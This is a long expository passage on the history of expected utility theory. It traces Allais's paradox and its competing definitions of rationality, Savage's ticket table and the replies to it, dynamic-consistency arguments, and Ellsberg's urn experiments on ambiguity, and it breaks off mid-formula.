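The philosopher Patrick Suppes accepted this point when he reviewed an expanded 1955 version of Allais's article. In *Review of Maurice Allais Critique des postulats et axiomes de l'école américaine*, Suppes (1959) compared Savage's axioms to rules of inference in logic. Logicians define a valid conclusion independently of their rules, as one that holds in every possible world where the premises hold, and then prove that the rules yield all such conclusions and no others. Suppes wrote that nobody had seriously tried to define rationality in a comparable way. He also pointed out that some of the American axioms have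 nothing to do with rationality, such as one that requires infinitely many states of the world.

Allais offered a definition of his own. A rational person pursues ends that are consistent with one another and uses means suited to them. He drew three requirements from this:

1. The person can rank the options consistently.
2. The person uses objective probabilities when they are available. Allais understood these as frequencies and thought that anyone who ignored them would fail in practice.
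3. The person never prefers a dominated lottery. Allais called this the axiom of absolute preference, and took its wording from Massé and Morlat.

A person can meet these three requirements without maximizing expected utility. One way is to score each lottery by its expected value in millions of francs plus half its smallest possible prize, and choose the lottery with the higher score. Lottery A scores 150 (100 plus 50), while B scores only 139 because it may yield nothing. C scores 11 and D scores 50, so the person chooses A over B and D over C. This rule ranks all lotteries consistently and uses the stated probabilities. It also never favors a dominated lottery, because the dominating one has a higher expected value and a smallest prize at least as large. The rule is crude and violates continuity as well as independence, but Allais's definition of rationality includes neither.

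Suppes found Allais's definition too vague for anyone to derive the three requirements from it, so he treated them as three more axioms. On that reading, Allais's theory was a step backward, because it ruled out less than the American theory did. Suppes wanted a theory that ruled out more. He observed that even Savage's axioms allow a person to form initial beliefs in intuitively irrational ways. He thought the counterexamples were appealing because of special psychological considerations that were irrelevant to a general theory of rationality.

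His objection has some force against the definition, since a critic could accuse Allais of choosing a weak set of axioms just as the Americans had chosen a strong one. Mongin conjectures that Allais expected this reply and added the last step of his argument to answer it.

### The experimental definition of rationality

Allais proposed to define rationality by observing the behavior of people whom everyone agrees are rational. He called this the "experimental definition of rationality". If people who are prudent, understand probability and are "rational by general consent" choose A and D in the paradox, then a theory that implies their choices are irrational is wrong about rationality.

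The appeal to the choices of sensible people is older than Allais. In *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions* (2008), Jallais, Pradier and Teira trace it to Daniel Bernoulli, who recommended his rule partly because it agreed with the practice of merchants insuring goods at sea. The French mathematician Condorcet used the same test against Bernoulli in 1784. He objected that a reasonable man goes into business only if he is nearly certain to keep what his family needs to live on, and very likely to lose no more than a given amount. Averages of utility do not capture such limits. Condorcet proposed to find out how men known to be wise, whose projects had succeeded, dealt with the problem in practice. On this reading, the choices of such people carry authority because their success is evidence that their methods work.

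This fits Allais less closely than it fits Bernoulli or Condorcet. Insurers have a record of success with risk, but Allais mostly relied on the fact that his subjects had studied probability. Mongin also doubts that Allais meant "prudent" in the old sense of practically wise. Allais wrote of a man who is "both reasonable and prudent", which suggests that he saw prudence as a separate trait, a concern to avoid harm, that a reasonable person might lack.

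Mongin finds a different idea of rationality in the article, though he admits that he is reading between the lines. On this view, a rational person makes choices that follow general rules they are prepared to answer for, and does not change course when an opponent objects. Allais gave himself as an example. The idea resembles Savage's test of an axiom, which is whether a person who notices that they have violated it wants to correct the violation.

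Allais did not make clear whether his argument showed that a rational person may sometimes depart from expected utility or, more strongly, that in some situations a rational person must. He was inclined toward the stronger conclusion, writing that for a very prudent man some implications of the American axiom "can to the contrary be entirely irrational". The weaker conclusion was enough to answer Samuelson, who had claimed in Paris that the axioms followed from the idea of rational choice under risk.

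### Two reasons for choosing A and D

Allais gave two reasons why a sensible person might choose A and then D. One is security, since A is the only one of the four lotteries that guarantees a prize. A prudent person may decline to give up a guaranteed fortune for the chance of a bigger one. Neither C nor D offers a guarantee, so the same person may choose between them by a bolder standard, such as the highest expected value. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science*, Allais (1988) called this "the preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty" and added that the paradox was only apparent.

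The other reason is that the chances in a lottery may complement one another, so a person should not value each one separately. Allais gave this reason when discussing his next counterexample, but it also applies to the paradox. A and C both include 11 chances in 100 of winning 100 million francs. In A the other 89 chances bring the same prize, which makes it certain, while in C they bring nothing. The same 11 chances may therefore be worth more to the person in A than in C.

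This contradicts Samuelson's point that prizes that exclude one another can't complement one another. Samuelson had defended independence in Paris by taking the possible events one at a time. According to Mongin, Allais was the only participant to object that this places the choice after chance has decided whether the common part comes up. A person who chooses beforehand faces the whole lottery, including the way its chances combine. Allais repeated the objection in the article, where he wrote that reasoning after the event "eliminates an essential component" of the problem.

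Security is the more natural of the two reasons, since people can see at once that A is certain. Few people comparing C with D will think back to the role the same 11 chances played in A. But complementarity is more general, because it can apply where no option is certain. Allais emphasised security in 1953, and several of his later writings omit complementarity. Mongin thinks this weakened his case.

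Neither reason proves that a rational person must choose A and D. Economists usually understand rationality as consistency, which does not determine how quickly the value of money should fall as wealth grows or how much a guarantee should count. Both reasons therefore support only the modest conclusion, and Allais needed a further argument to reach the ambitious one.

### Utility as strength of preference

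Allais also disagreed with the Americans about what utility is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's followers used $u$ only to represent a ranking of gambles. Allais held the older view that utility measures how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, and that one can find it without mentioning risk. For instance, he asked people whether their preference for inheriting 10 million francs over nothing was stronger than their preference for inheriting 150 million over 10 million. Answers to such questions yield what he called psychological values.

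A woman might prefer inheriting 10 million francs to inheriting nothing as strongly as she prefers 150 million to 10 million. If no inheritance has a psychological value of 0 for her and 150 million has a value of 10, then 10 million has a value of 5. Suppose she can choose between 10 million for certain and an even chance of 150 million or nothing. Both options have an average psychological value of 5. Allais thought that she might still reasonably prefer the certain sum out of prudence, because the gamble spreads the values far apart. Another person with the same psychological values might enjoy risk and take the gamble. Allais regarded this spread as the fundamental psychological element in risk, and he thought the American School's basic mistake was to neglect it.

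Savage or Friedman could reply that they had neglected nothing. If the woman prefers the certain 10 million, then the utility of 10 million is more than 5 on the scale inferred from her gambles. Her caution is already included in $u$, which was never meant to measure strength of preference. This reply works for any single choice of this kind, but it fails when someone chooses both A and D, because no value of $u(500)$ is consistent with both choices. The paradox therefore supported Allais's theory of utility by showing an attitude to risk that no adjustment of $u$ could account for.

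Mongin observes that the two disputes are nevertheless independent. A person might agree with Allais that utility measures strength of preference and still think it rational to maximise average utility, or might regard all talk of strength of preference as meaningless and still choose A and D.

### The questionnaire of 1952

Allais first tried his problems on experts. *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (Conversable Economist, 2022) quotes a 1991 account by the economist Bertrand Munier, which says that Allais put the questions to several people at the Paris conference, including supporters of the theory such as de Finetti. Most of them, including Savage, chose A and D. Savage admitted his own choice, but the rest of the account relies on later testimony.

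Later in 1952 Allais organised what he called a poll. He posted a long questionnaire to selected correspondents, including Savage and Friedman, and gave a shorter version to members of a seminar he ran in Paris. He kept about a hundred sets of answers. *La psychologie de l'homme rationnel devant le risque* (Allais 1953), published in the journal of the Paris statistical society, included the questions but not the results. Allais explained in 1988 that he had chosen people with a good knowledge of probability so that he could consider them rational. The poll thus applied the experimental definition of rationality, with Allais deciding in advance who counted as rational.

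Allais mainly wanted the poll to measure his subjects' psychological values, and most of its questions, like the one about inheritances, served that purpose. The paradox and the other counterexamples appeared among these questions without special emphasis.

Allais took more than twenty years to publish the results of his poll. He was busy with other work and analysed the answers only between 1974 and 1976. Until 1979 he had said little more about the poll than that it supported him. That year he published "selected findings" in *Expected Utility Hypotheses and the Allais Paradox*, a volume he edited with the Norwegian economist Ole Hagen, which also established the name "Allais paradox". The findings cover the counterexamples in about a dozen lines of a note. For the paradox, 46 per cent of the answers violated expected utility, a lower rate than for the other counterexamples in the questionnaire.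 Allais did not explore the difference, and later requests for more of the data were unsuccessful.

If Allais had identified rational people correctly, 46 per cent of them violated the theory on this question, which is hard to reconcile with Samuelson's claim that rationality requires it. But more than half did not. The choices of a group divided in this way can suggest that A and D are permissible, but they can't show that a rational person ought to choose them. Allais drew a stronger result from the whole questionnaire. He reported that he could not find an index whose average explained the choices of any subject, though he could measure every subject's psychological value without using risky choices. He also found that a single person's utility curve varied with the kind of question he used to measure it, which should not happen if the person maximises expected utility. Later experimenters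 repeatedly confirmed this variation.

Mongin does not consider the poll a model experiment, because Allais had no systematic principle for selecting respondents, asked the two groups different questions, and mostly asked about choices remote from real decisions. The statistical analysis hardly went beyond percentages and averages. The American psychologist Ward Edwards dismissed the questionnaire as unusable in 1954. Critics have also mocked the assumption that a technical education is a sign of rationality, which they saw as the prejudice of a graduate of the École Polytechnique, the elite engineering school where Allais had studied.

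### Was the paradox about facts or about norms?

Economists now usually present the paradox as an experiment that refuted a theory of behaviour, but historians disagree about whether Allais meant it that way. Heukelom comes close to saying he did. He holds that Allais treated axioms as empirical claims and Savage did not. If so, the two men were arguing about different questions.

Mongin, in *Le paradoxe d'Allais* (2014) and again in a 2019 article, argues instead that Allais aimed his examples at the rational man of his title. Allais began by granting that expected utility theory was false of real people, so showing this again would have been pointless. Guala had earlier argued along similar lines in *The logic of normative falsification* (2001), holding that the controversy over how to define rational decision was crucial in making the paradox count as evidence against the theory.

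The 1953 paper favours Mongin and Guala's reading of what Allais was trying to prove, but how he tried to prove it gives more support to Heukelom's. Allais ran a survey, called his own account of choice a "positive theory", and in 1988 described the purpose of the poll as "to test empirically the conflicting doctrines regarding rational behaviour". This fits his view that people's behaviour can be evidence about what is rational, provided there is good reason to call those people rational.

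## How did defenders of expected utility answer Allais?

Savage was among the people whose choices Allais counted as evidence about rationality, and he never denied choosing as Allais expected. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he argued that his choice was a mistake and explained how he came to correct it. Samuelson had already defended independence in Paris on similar lines, and later theorists developed the same idea into an argument about carrying out plans. None of these defences requires that people follow the theory's rules.

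### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage restated Allais's lotteries A to D as Gambles 1 to 4. He kept the probabilities but changed the prizes from 100 million and 500 million francs to $500,000 and $2,500,000.

Savage called the usual pair of preferences, Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, "intuitively acceptable". He thought readers who did not find it appealing would find an example that appealed to them after trying a few other prizes and probabilities. He accepted that anyone who still holds such a pair of preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the sure-thing principle, much as Bernoulli had to abandon expected value. But he held that a person who has tentatively accepted a theory should first study the troublesome case and decide whether to trust the first impression or the theory. Mongin points out that moral philosophers do the same when they adjust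 principles and particular judgements until the two agree, a method they call reflective equilibrium.

Savage then imagined a way of carrying out the gambles, with a lottery of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | $2,500,000 | 0 |

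If a ticket from 12 to 100 comes up, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 2, and Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 4. Savage therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, on which Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 is identical to Gamble 2. Both choices then depend on whether he would trade a gift of $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of winning $2,500,000. He thought everyone should agree that this was the question, but that the answer was a matter of taste. He preferred to keep the gift, so he chose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and, contrary to his first reaction, Gamble 3 over Gamble 4. A bolder person could make the trade both times and choose Gambles 2 and 4. The argument rules out only making the trade in one choice and refusing it in the other.

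Savage wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt the attraction of his original choices. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, because a total of $2,228.41 seems hardly different. The man realises his mistake when he considers that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car.

### Must someone who values certainty accept the table?

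Allais had specified only prizes and probabilities. Savage's table also fixes which tickets win, which turns the gambles into acts over states and moves the dispute from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom to his own sure-thing principle. He said only that this was "one way" to realise the gambles. As Mongin reports, Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that there are others. Suppose the winning tickets of Gamble 4 are 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11:

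| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $2,500,000 |

The probabilities are still the ones Allais stated, but Gambles 3 and 4 now have the same outcome only on tickets 12 to 90. Without those tickets, the choice is between winning $500,000 on tickets 1 to 11 and winning $2,500,000 on tickets 91 to 100, which does not match the choice between Gambles 1 and 2. In this arrangement a person can prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 without violating the sure-thing principle. Mongin therefore calls Savage's reasoning specious, and says that Savage, deliberately or not, picked the kind of special case in which it works.

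Hagen's objection shows that Savage needed a premise he did not stress, that only prizes and probabilities matter. But Allais's preferences still conflict with the sure-thing principle if that premise holds. Gamble 4 offers the same prize at the same probability in both tables, so anyone who accepts the premise is indifferent between the two versions. If they prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 in Hagen's table, they must also prefer it in Savage's, where the preference conflicts with the principle. They could avoid the conflict only by caring which tickets win, even though every ticket has the same chance. A person who dreads regret might care, since regret depends on what the other gamble would have paid on the same ticket. But Allais described lotteries by their probabilities alone, so he had to reject the sure-thing principle.

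Someone who values certainty has a reason to reject Savage's argument. Gamble 1 appeals to her because all hundred tickets pay. Savage sets aside tickets 12 to 100 because they favour neither gamble, and she can agree with him about each ticket taken separately. But certainty depends on all the tickets together. Without tickets 12 to 100, Gambles 1 and 3 look alike, although Gamble 1 always pays and Gamble 3 pays nothing 89 times in 100. In the choice between Gambles 3 and 4, Savage's "outright gift" is certain only if one of the other eleven tickets is drawn. She can therefore reject his conclusion, but only by giving up the sure-thing principle. Savage did not claim he could force the choice on her. He wrote elsewhere in the chapter that the intuitive appeal of an assumption "can at most be indicated, not proved".

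### What kind of error did Savage correct?

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, ask what Savage did when he changed his mind. They use the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning, in which a person calls some attitudes to mind and forms a new one that seems to follow from them. On this account, reasoning can add an attitude but can't remove one. Broome also complains that many writers state what rationality requires and assume that people can reason their way to it.

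Dietrich and colleagues divide Savage's change of mind into four stages:

1. Savage starts with the preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 that he formed when he saw the percentages.
2. He looks at the ticket table and consults his taste. Assuming that one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, he prefers Gamble 3. Assuming that none of them does, he is indifferent.
3. He reasons from these attitudes, and from the fact that one of tickets 1 to 11 may come up, to an overall preference for Gamble 3.
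4. He now has two contradictory preferences, and the one for Gamble 4 disappears.

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage escapes Broome's complaint because he applied a rule that seemed right to him to preferences he found he had, rather than arguing that his axiom demanded a certain preference and then trying to have it. But the disappearance of his preference for Gamble 4 at the last stage was not reasoning, and reasoning doesn't explain why he lost that preference rather than another. His new preference rests on the taste he consulted at stage 2, which was as immediate a reaction as his original liking for Gamble 4. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that he kept the new preference because he approved of the table as a way of looking at gambles, which was natural for someone whose theory is built on acts and states.

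They then look for an error that other people would have to recognise and do not find one. Savage's first choice involved no faulty reasoning, since it was an immediate reaction. He had not misread the gambles, because Allais gave him every prize and probability, and he had not acted against his better judgement. His car radio example does not identify an error either. A price of $93.85 looks large by itself and small beside the price of a car, just as one percentage point looks large between 0 and 1 and small between 89 and 90. Savage does not explain why one comparison is correct and the other mistaken, and shows only that he no longer endorsed the preference he called an error.

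This limits what others can conclude from Savage's example. Some behavioural economists, including Richard Thaler, defend policies that steer people's choices by arguing that the policies reduce what people themselves would call errors. Savage's change of mind does not show that choosing Gambles 1 and 4 is such an error. Another person led through the same stages might agree with each step and then lose her preference for Gamble 3 instead. Or she might give up Gamble 4 and want it again as soon as she saw the percentages.

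The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed calling a choice irrational for a person if the person wishes to change it after someone explains the analysis. Dietrich and colleagues doubt that Savage would have accepted a majority verdict reached by this test. Savage saw the sure-thing principle as something like a rule of logic, and he was entitled to go on arguing for it even if careful people rejected it.

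### Samuelson's defence of independence

In Paris, Samuelson also argued by setting aside what two options share, as in the argument about the watch and the camera. Suppose two tickets both give you lottery $r$ with probability $1-\alpha$, and otherwise one gives you $p$ and the other $q$. Since both tickets give you the same chance of $r$, only your preference between $p$ and $q$ can decide the choice, as independence requires.

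Mongin finds the same gap here as in Savage's table, because Samuelson tacitly placed $p$ and $q$ on the same event. Suppose $\alpha$ is one half and a draw from ten numbered balls decides the outcome. Samuelson's argument works if one ticket gives $p$ on balls 1 to 5, the other gives $q$ on the same balls, and both give $r$ on the rest. If the second ticket instead gives $q$ on balls 2 to 6, each ticket still has an even chance of $r$, but the first now gives $p$ on ball 1 where the second gives $r$, and $r$ on ball 6 where the second gives $q$. Both tickets give $r$ only on balls 7 to 10. As with Savage, the argument holds once one grants that only the probabilities matter.

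Allais's own objection, that Samuelson reasoned as if the draw had already taken place, is harder to answer. A defender of independence can respond by asking whether a person would make the same choice before the draw as after it.

### The argument from keeping to a plan

This argument uses a decision tree, a diagram that shows choices and chance events in the order they happen. The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa applied it to Allais's problem in 1968.

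Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which 11 are red. If the ball drawn is not red, you receive a consolation prize and the game ends. If it is red, you choose between $500,000 in cash and a ticket with a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. You know the consolation prize before the draw, and you can plan what to do if the ball is red. The ticket is Allais's ticket L in dollars, so each plan amounts to one of Savage's gambles:

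| Consolation prize | Plan to take the cash | Plan to take the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 |
| Nothing | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |

A person who prefers Gambles 1 and 4 will plan to take the cash if there is a consolation prize and the ticket if there is none. Once a red ball comes up, the consolation prize is out of reach, and she faces the same choice between cash and ticket in both games. The argument also requires her to consider, at each point, only what can still happen (consequentialism) and to do what she planned (dynamic consistency). Under consequentialism she must choose the same way in both games, so she breaks one of her plans. If she takes the cash, she ends up with Gamble 3 in the game without a consolation prize, although she ranked Gamble 4 above it. If she takes the ticket, she ends up with Gamble 2 in the other game, although she ranked Gamble 1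 above it.

The same reasoning applies to any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$. The plans $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ and $\alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$ lead to the same later choice between $p$ and $q$. Someone who ignores $r$ once it can no longer occur, and who always keeps to her plan, must rank the two plans as she ranks $p$ and $q$. This is the independence axiom, provided she treats a gamble in stages as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities.

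Breaking the plan can also cost money. Suppose she holds Gamble 3 and would take the cash after a red ball. She would pay a small fee to exchange Gamble 3 for Gamble 4 before the draw, then pay again to exchange the ticket for cash if a red ball came up. That would leave her with what Gamble 3 would have given her, less two fees. A person with foresight would refuse the first exchange, but would then have to treat Gamble 4 as unavailable unless someone could hold her to her plan. Savage did not use such arguments to defend his axioms. Dietrich and colleagues think he was wise, because Robin Cubitt and Sugden later showed that such arguments are not valid in general.

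### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, agreed that a rational person keeps to her plans but denied that she must ignore the risks she has already run. He argued that a risk she has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but can still be relevant to her choices. Similarly, the dinner a person has just eaten affects what she wants next, and nobody thinks this irrational.

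Let $V$ be the function by which she ranks whole lotteries. After a red ball, Machina's chooser prefers $p$ to $q$ if

$$V(\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r) > V(\alpha q + (1-\alpha) r),$$

which is the comparison she made before the draw. In the game without a consolation prize, she has just survived an 89 per cent chance of getting nothing, and she takes the ticket. In the game with one, she was sure of a fortune from the start and takes the cash. She violates independence but carries out both plans, and she never pays to reverse an exchange.

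A familiar example shows why the past might matter. A mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it but prefers to toss a coin, because that is fair. When the coin favours her daughter, the mother still has one treat and two children, but she gives her daughter the treat without tossing again because her son has already had his chance.

A defender of expected utility can reply that the mother cares about two different outcomes, a treat won in a fair toss and a treat handed over without one. The same reply works for Allais's gambles. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of 1.2, but getting nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 has a utility of −2. Gamble 2 then has an expected utility of $0.12 + 0.89 - 0.02 = 0.99$, which is less than the 1 of Gamble 1, while Gamble 4 has 0.12, which is more than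 the 0.11 of Gamble 3. With these utilities, expected utility is consistent with choosing Gambles 1 and 4, the choices that were supposed to refute it.

Savage illustrated this manoeuvre with a pilot who seems to risk his life in a stunt for nothing, but who needs to convince his colleagues of his courage. He wrote that some reinterpretations of this kind are acceptable, but others are so strained that they turn the theory into a tautology, and no firm rule separates them. Instead of using this manoeuvre against Allais, he changed his own choice.

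Machina's position also has a drawback. He must allow two people with the same tastes and wealth, facing the same choice between cash and a ticket, to choose differently because of what nearly happened to each. Many theorists find it so natural to ignore such history that they count this against any alternative to expected utility. The decision tree can't settle the matter, since it shows only that a person can't ignore past risks, keep to every plan and still violate independence. Mongin notes that this debate is hard to connect with Allais's own defence of his paradox, though he is willing, "with some generosity", to read Allais's objection to Samuelson as an ancestor of Machina's.

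### Did Allais cause a "normative retreat"?

Savage's reply to Allais is about how people ought to choose. This seems to fit the story that the paradox led defenders of expected utility to stop presenting it as a description of how people choose and to present it as a normative theory instead. Jallais and colleagues write that empirical failures of the theory, such as the one Allais found, prompted Savage to propose expected utility as part of a normative theory. Mongin suspects that the story began as an oral tradition among decision theorists.

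The Paris discussions contradict the story, and so do letters from 1950, in which Moscati finds Savage already revising his reasons for supporting expected utility theory. Even if Allais showed Savage the paradox during the conference, Savage had begun to change his view two years earlier.

The layout of Savage's chapter also counts against the story that Allais's paradox drove him to give up expected utility as a description of behaviour. He answered his critics under separate headings. One criticism was that real people flagrantly depart from the theory. He agreed that they often do, but replied that a crude theory can still be useful in some contexts, citing physics as evidence that a theory need not be absolutely true to be worth keeping. He put Allais's gambles under another heading, the criticism that introspection shows the sure-thing principle to be *normatively* unsatisfactory, so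 he did not treat the example as a finding about behaviour. He mentioned Allais's poll only in a footnote, as announced but not yet published. He also continued to claim a modest descriptive use for the theory after he learned of the paradox.

The normative reading did make the paradox easier to set aside. A survey of people who violated the theory proved little to someone who used it only as a standard, and Savage had shown in print how to deal with one's own violations. According to Jallais and colleagues, most people regarded the paradox as an anecdote by the end of the 1950s.

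## What did Ellsberg show in 1961, and how does it differ from Allais's finding?

Allais had challenged expected utility using gambles with known odds. Savage had built his theory for the far larger set of decisions in which the odds are not given. Ellsberg found that in such decisions some people violated the sure-thing principle and, after thinking it over, saw no reason to change their choices.

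### From roulette wheels to matchboxes

In a 1954 article drawn from his Harvard undergraduate thesis on von Neumann and Morgenstern, Ellsberg called independence the most plausible of the axioms. Zappia (2016), in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions*, takes this as a sign that he began close to the mainstream. Savage's book had come out by the time Ellsberg returned to Harvard in 1957, after serving in the Marines. He found its reasoning compelling, but he could not believe that all uncertainty could be reduced to something like the spin of a fair roulette wheel. He began to look for choices that would give Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty a meaning in behaviour, so that an observer could tell whether people were using probabilities at all.

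Ellsberg (2001) recalled in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, his doctoral thesis, finished in 1962, that until the autumn of 1957 he mainly suspected the postulate that the size of the prize must not affect which event a person bets on. He was surprised when the counterexamples that finally worked broke the sure-thing principle instead. In 1962 the economist Jacques Drèze dryly reminded him that he had once urged Drèze to stop attacking that principle and look for easier targets.

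The closest model for Ellsberg's examples is an experiment by John Chipman, who had supervised Ellsberg's undergraduate thesis. In July 1957, at the University of Minnesota, Chipman broke kitchen matches in two and filled boxes with the heads and stems. Subjects knew the proportions in some boxes (60 heads to 40 stems, 50 to 50, or 40 to 60) but saw only a sample of ten pieces from the others. They chose which box to draw from and won 25 cents if they drew a head. In one session the choice was between a box with 50 heads and 50 stems and a box of unknown contents whose sample had five of each.

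Chipman presented this work in December 1957, and Ellsberg showed his own examples to Savage in February 1958. Ellsberg could therefore have taken the idea from Chipman, but the dates do not prove that he did. In print, Ellsberg called the two experiments almost identical and described Chipman's work as independent of his own and largely earlier.

### Two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, November 1961), Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. The other holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. A bet on a colour pays $100 if the ball drawn is that colour and nothing otherwise.

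Within each urn, people are typically indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. But most prefer the known urn to the unknown one, both when betting on red and when betting on black. A small minority prefer the unknown urn for both colors.

Suppose a person in the majority gives red a probability of $k$ in the known urn and $r$ in the unknown one. The choice between the two bets on red implies $k > r$. The choice between the two bets on black implies $1-k > 1-r$, which means $k < r$. No pair of numbers satisfies both. Suspecting that the unknown urn is short of red balls does not explain both choices, because someone who suspects this should prefer to bet on black from that urn.

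To find which axiom fails, Ellsberg stamped each ball with the urn it came from and poured all 200 into one urn. The rest of the argument has four steps.

| Step | Preferred bet wins on | Other bet wins on | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red, known | red, unknown | the usual choice |
| 2 | red, known; black, known | red, unknown; black, known | both bets now also win on black, known (sure-thing principle) |
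| 3 | red, unknown; black, unknown | red, unknown; black, known | the preferred bet gives way to one just as good, which also wins on 100 balls of the 200 (ordering) |
| 4 | black, unknown | black, known | neither bet wins on red, unknown, any longer (sure-thing principle) |

The last line contradicts the majority's other choice, black from the known urn. Someone who makes both choices must therefore violate either ordering or the sure-thing principle, but this example does not show which.

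Knight had imagined almost the same comparison in 1921, and thought that a man who did not know the proportions would in practice have to act as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg found the passage long after he had begun asking people the question, and their answers contradicted Knight's view. When he let them imagine a small sample from the unknown urn, with one red ball and one black or two of each, they were somewhat less reluctant to draw from it, but the pattern persisted.

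### One urn, three colours

Ellsberg's other example tests the sure-thing principle alone, and economists usually mean this one when they speak of the Ellsberg paradox. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The reader chooses between the first two bets below, and then between the last two.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
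| on red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| on black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| on red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| on black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. Less often, they make the opposite choice in both pairs. Both patterns violate the sure-thing principle. The two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second, so under the principle yellow should not affect the choice. Anyone who prefers red to black should therefore also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow.

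The usual choices fit no subjective probabilities either. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $100 at 1, and let $p_R$, $p_B$ and $p_Y$ be the probabilities of the three colours. The preference for red over black means

$$p_R > p_B,$$

while the preference for black or yellow over red or yellow means

$$p_B + p_Y > p_R + p_Y, \quad\text{so}\quad p_B > p_R.$$

With only two prizes, the shape of the utility function does not affect the calculation. The choices rule out even a ranking of the colours by likelihood, because they imply that red is more likely than black and also that not-red is more likely than not-black.

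The usual choices are attractive because their chances of winning are known. A bet on red has a one-in-three chance of winning, while the chance for a bet on black lies anywhere between zero and two in three. When yellow also pays, a bet on black or yellow has exactly a two-in-three chance, while the chance for red or yellow lies anywhere between one in three and certainty.

### Who stood by their choices

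Ellsberg relied on hypothetical questions rather than a laboratory experiment. According to Zappia, he asked them in private conversation and at seminars he gave at Chicago, Harvard, Northwestern, Yale and RAND, the military research institute in California that he had joined in 1959. He gave people time to think, showed them how their answers conflicted with the axioms, and let them change their minds.

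This method suited his question because, by Savage's own standard, only a preference that survives thorough deliberation counts against the sure-thing principle. A subject might gladly correct a quick choice made in a laboratory. Zappia argues that Ellsberg took this test from Savage's answer to Allais and applied it to Savage's own theory. Ellsberg admired Savage for opening the theory to refutation by any reader, but he objected to Marschak's claim that the choice of norms is a problem in logic and not in psychology. Ellsberg replied that logic determines whether a set of axioms is consistent, but whether thoughtful people accept them as a guide is a matter of fact.

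The theorists Ellsberg asked disagreed. Samuelson, the economist Gérard Debreu and the statistician Robert Schlaifer kept to the axioms, or said they would. Raiffa was at first inclined to violate them, but he felt guilty and went back to further analysis. Marschak and Norman Dalkey, who had both done early work on the independence axiom, violated them "cheerfully, even with gusto". Others did so sadly but persistently. Ellsberg wrote that this last group had decided to satisfy their preferences and let the axioms satisfy themselves, a phrase Samuelson had coined in 1950, when he still opposed the theory.

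Ellsberg reported that Savage, "when last tested by me", also stood by choices that violated his own postulate, and added that he had been reluctant to test Savage again. Ellsberg is the only source for this. Savage did not dispute it in print, and his only published comment on the article was a line in the 1972 edition of his book listing it as a key reference on one kind of departure from his theory.

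Ellsberg's reports are poor evidence of how common the choices were, because he gave no counts and was not a neutral interviewer, having just explained the puzzle to his audience. They are better evidence against Savage's claim in Paris that nobody would want to violate his axioms deliberately. A few people who understand the axioms and still choose to break them are enough to refute that claim. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, note that Ellsberg could safely assume his respondents were reasonable. Ellsberg's respondents included people who had built the theory, whereas Allais had to argue that his were rational because they knew probability. Ellsberg later called those who persisted in their choices deliberate violators.

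### Ambiguity and Ellsberg's rule

Ellsberg thought that people who answered so persistently must be following some principle, and he began by ruling out existing ones. Decision theorists had proposed several rules for cases of complete ignorance. Under the minimax rule, for instance, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But all four bets on the three-colour urn pay nothing at worst and $100 at best, so a person who considered only the best and worst outcomes would be indifferent between them.

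Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about the quality of their information as well as about prizes and likelihoods. The three-colour urn falls between plain risk and complete ignorance, since the chooser knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Ambiguity can also be high when there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts or seems unreliable. Ellsberg imagined an American who knows nothing about cricket. If a coin decides whether England or Australia bats first, the American will probably bet on the result just as Savage's axioms require, but he may behave quite differently if forced to gamble heavily on England winning the match.

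To describe such behaviour, Ellsberg adapted a proposal by the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. The chooser has a best estimate of the probabilities but can't rule out a range of others. For each bet $x$, let $est_x$ be its expected utility under the best estimate, and let $min_x$ be its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the range. The chooser then picks the bet with the highest value of

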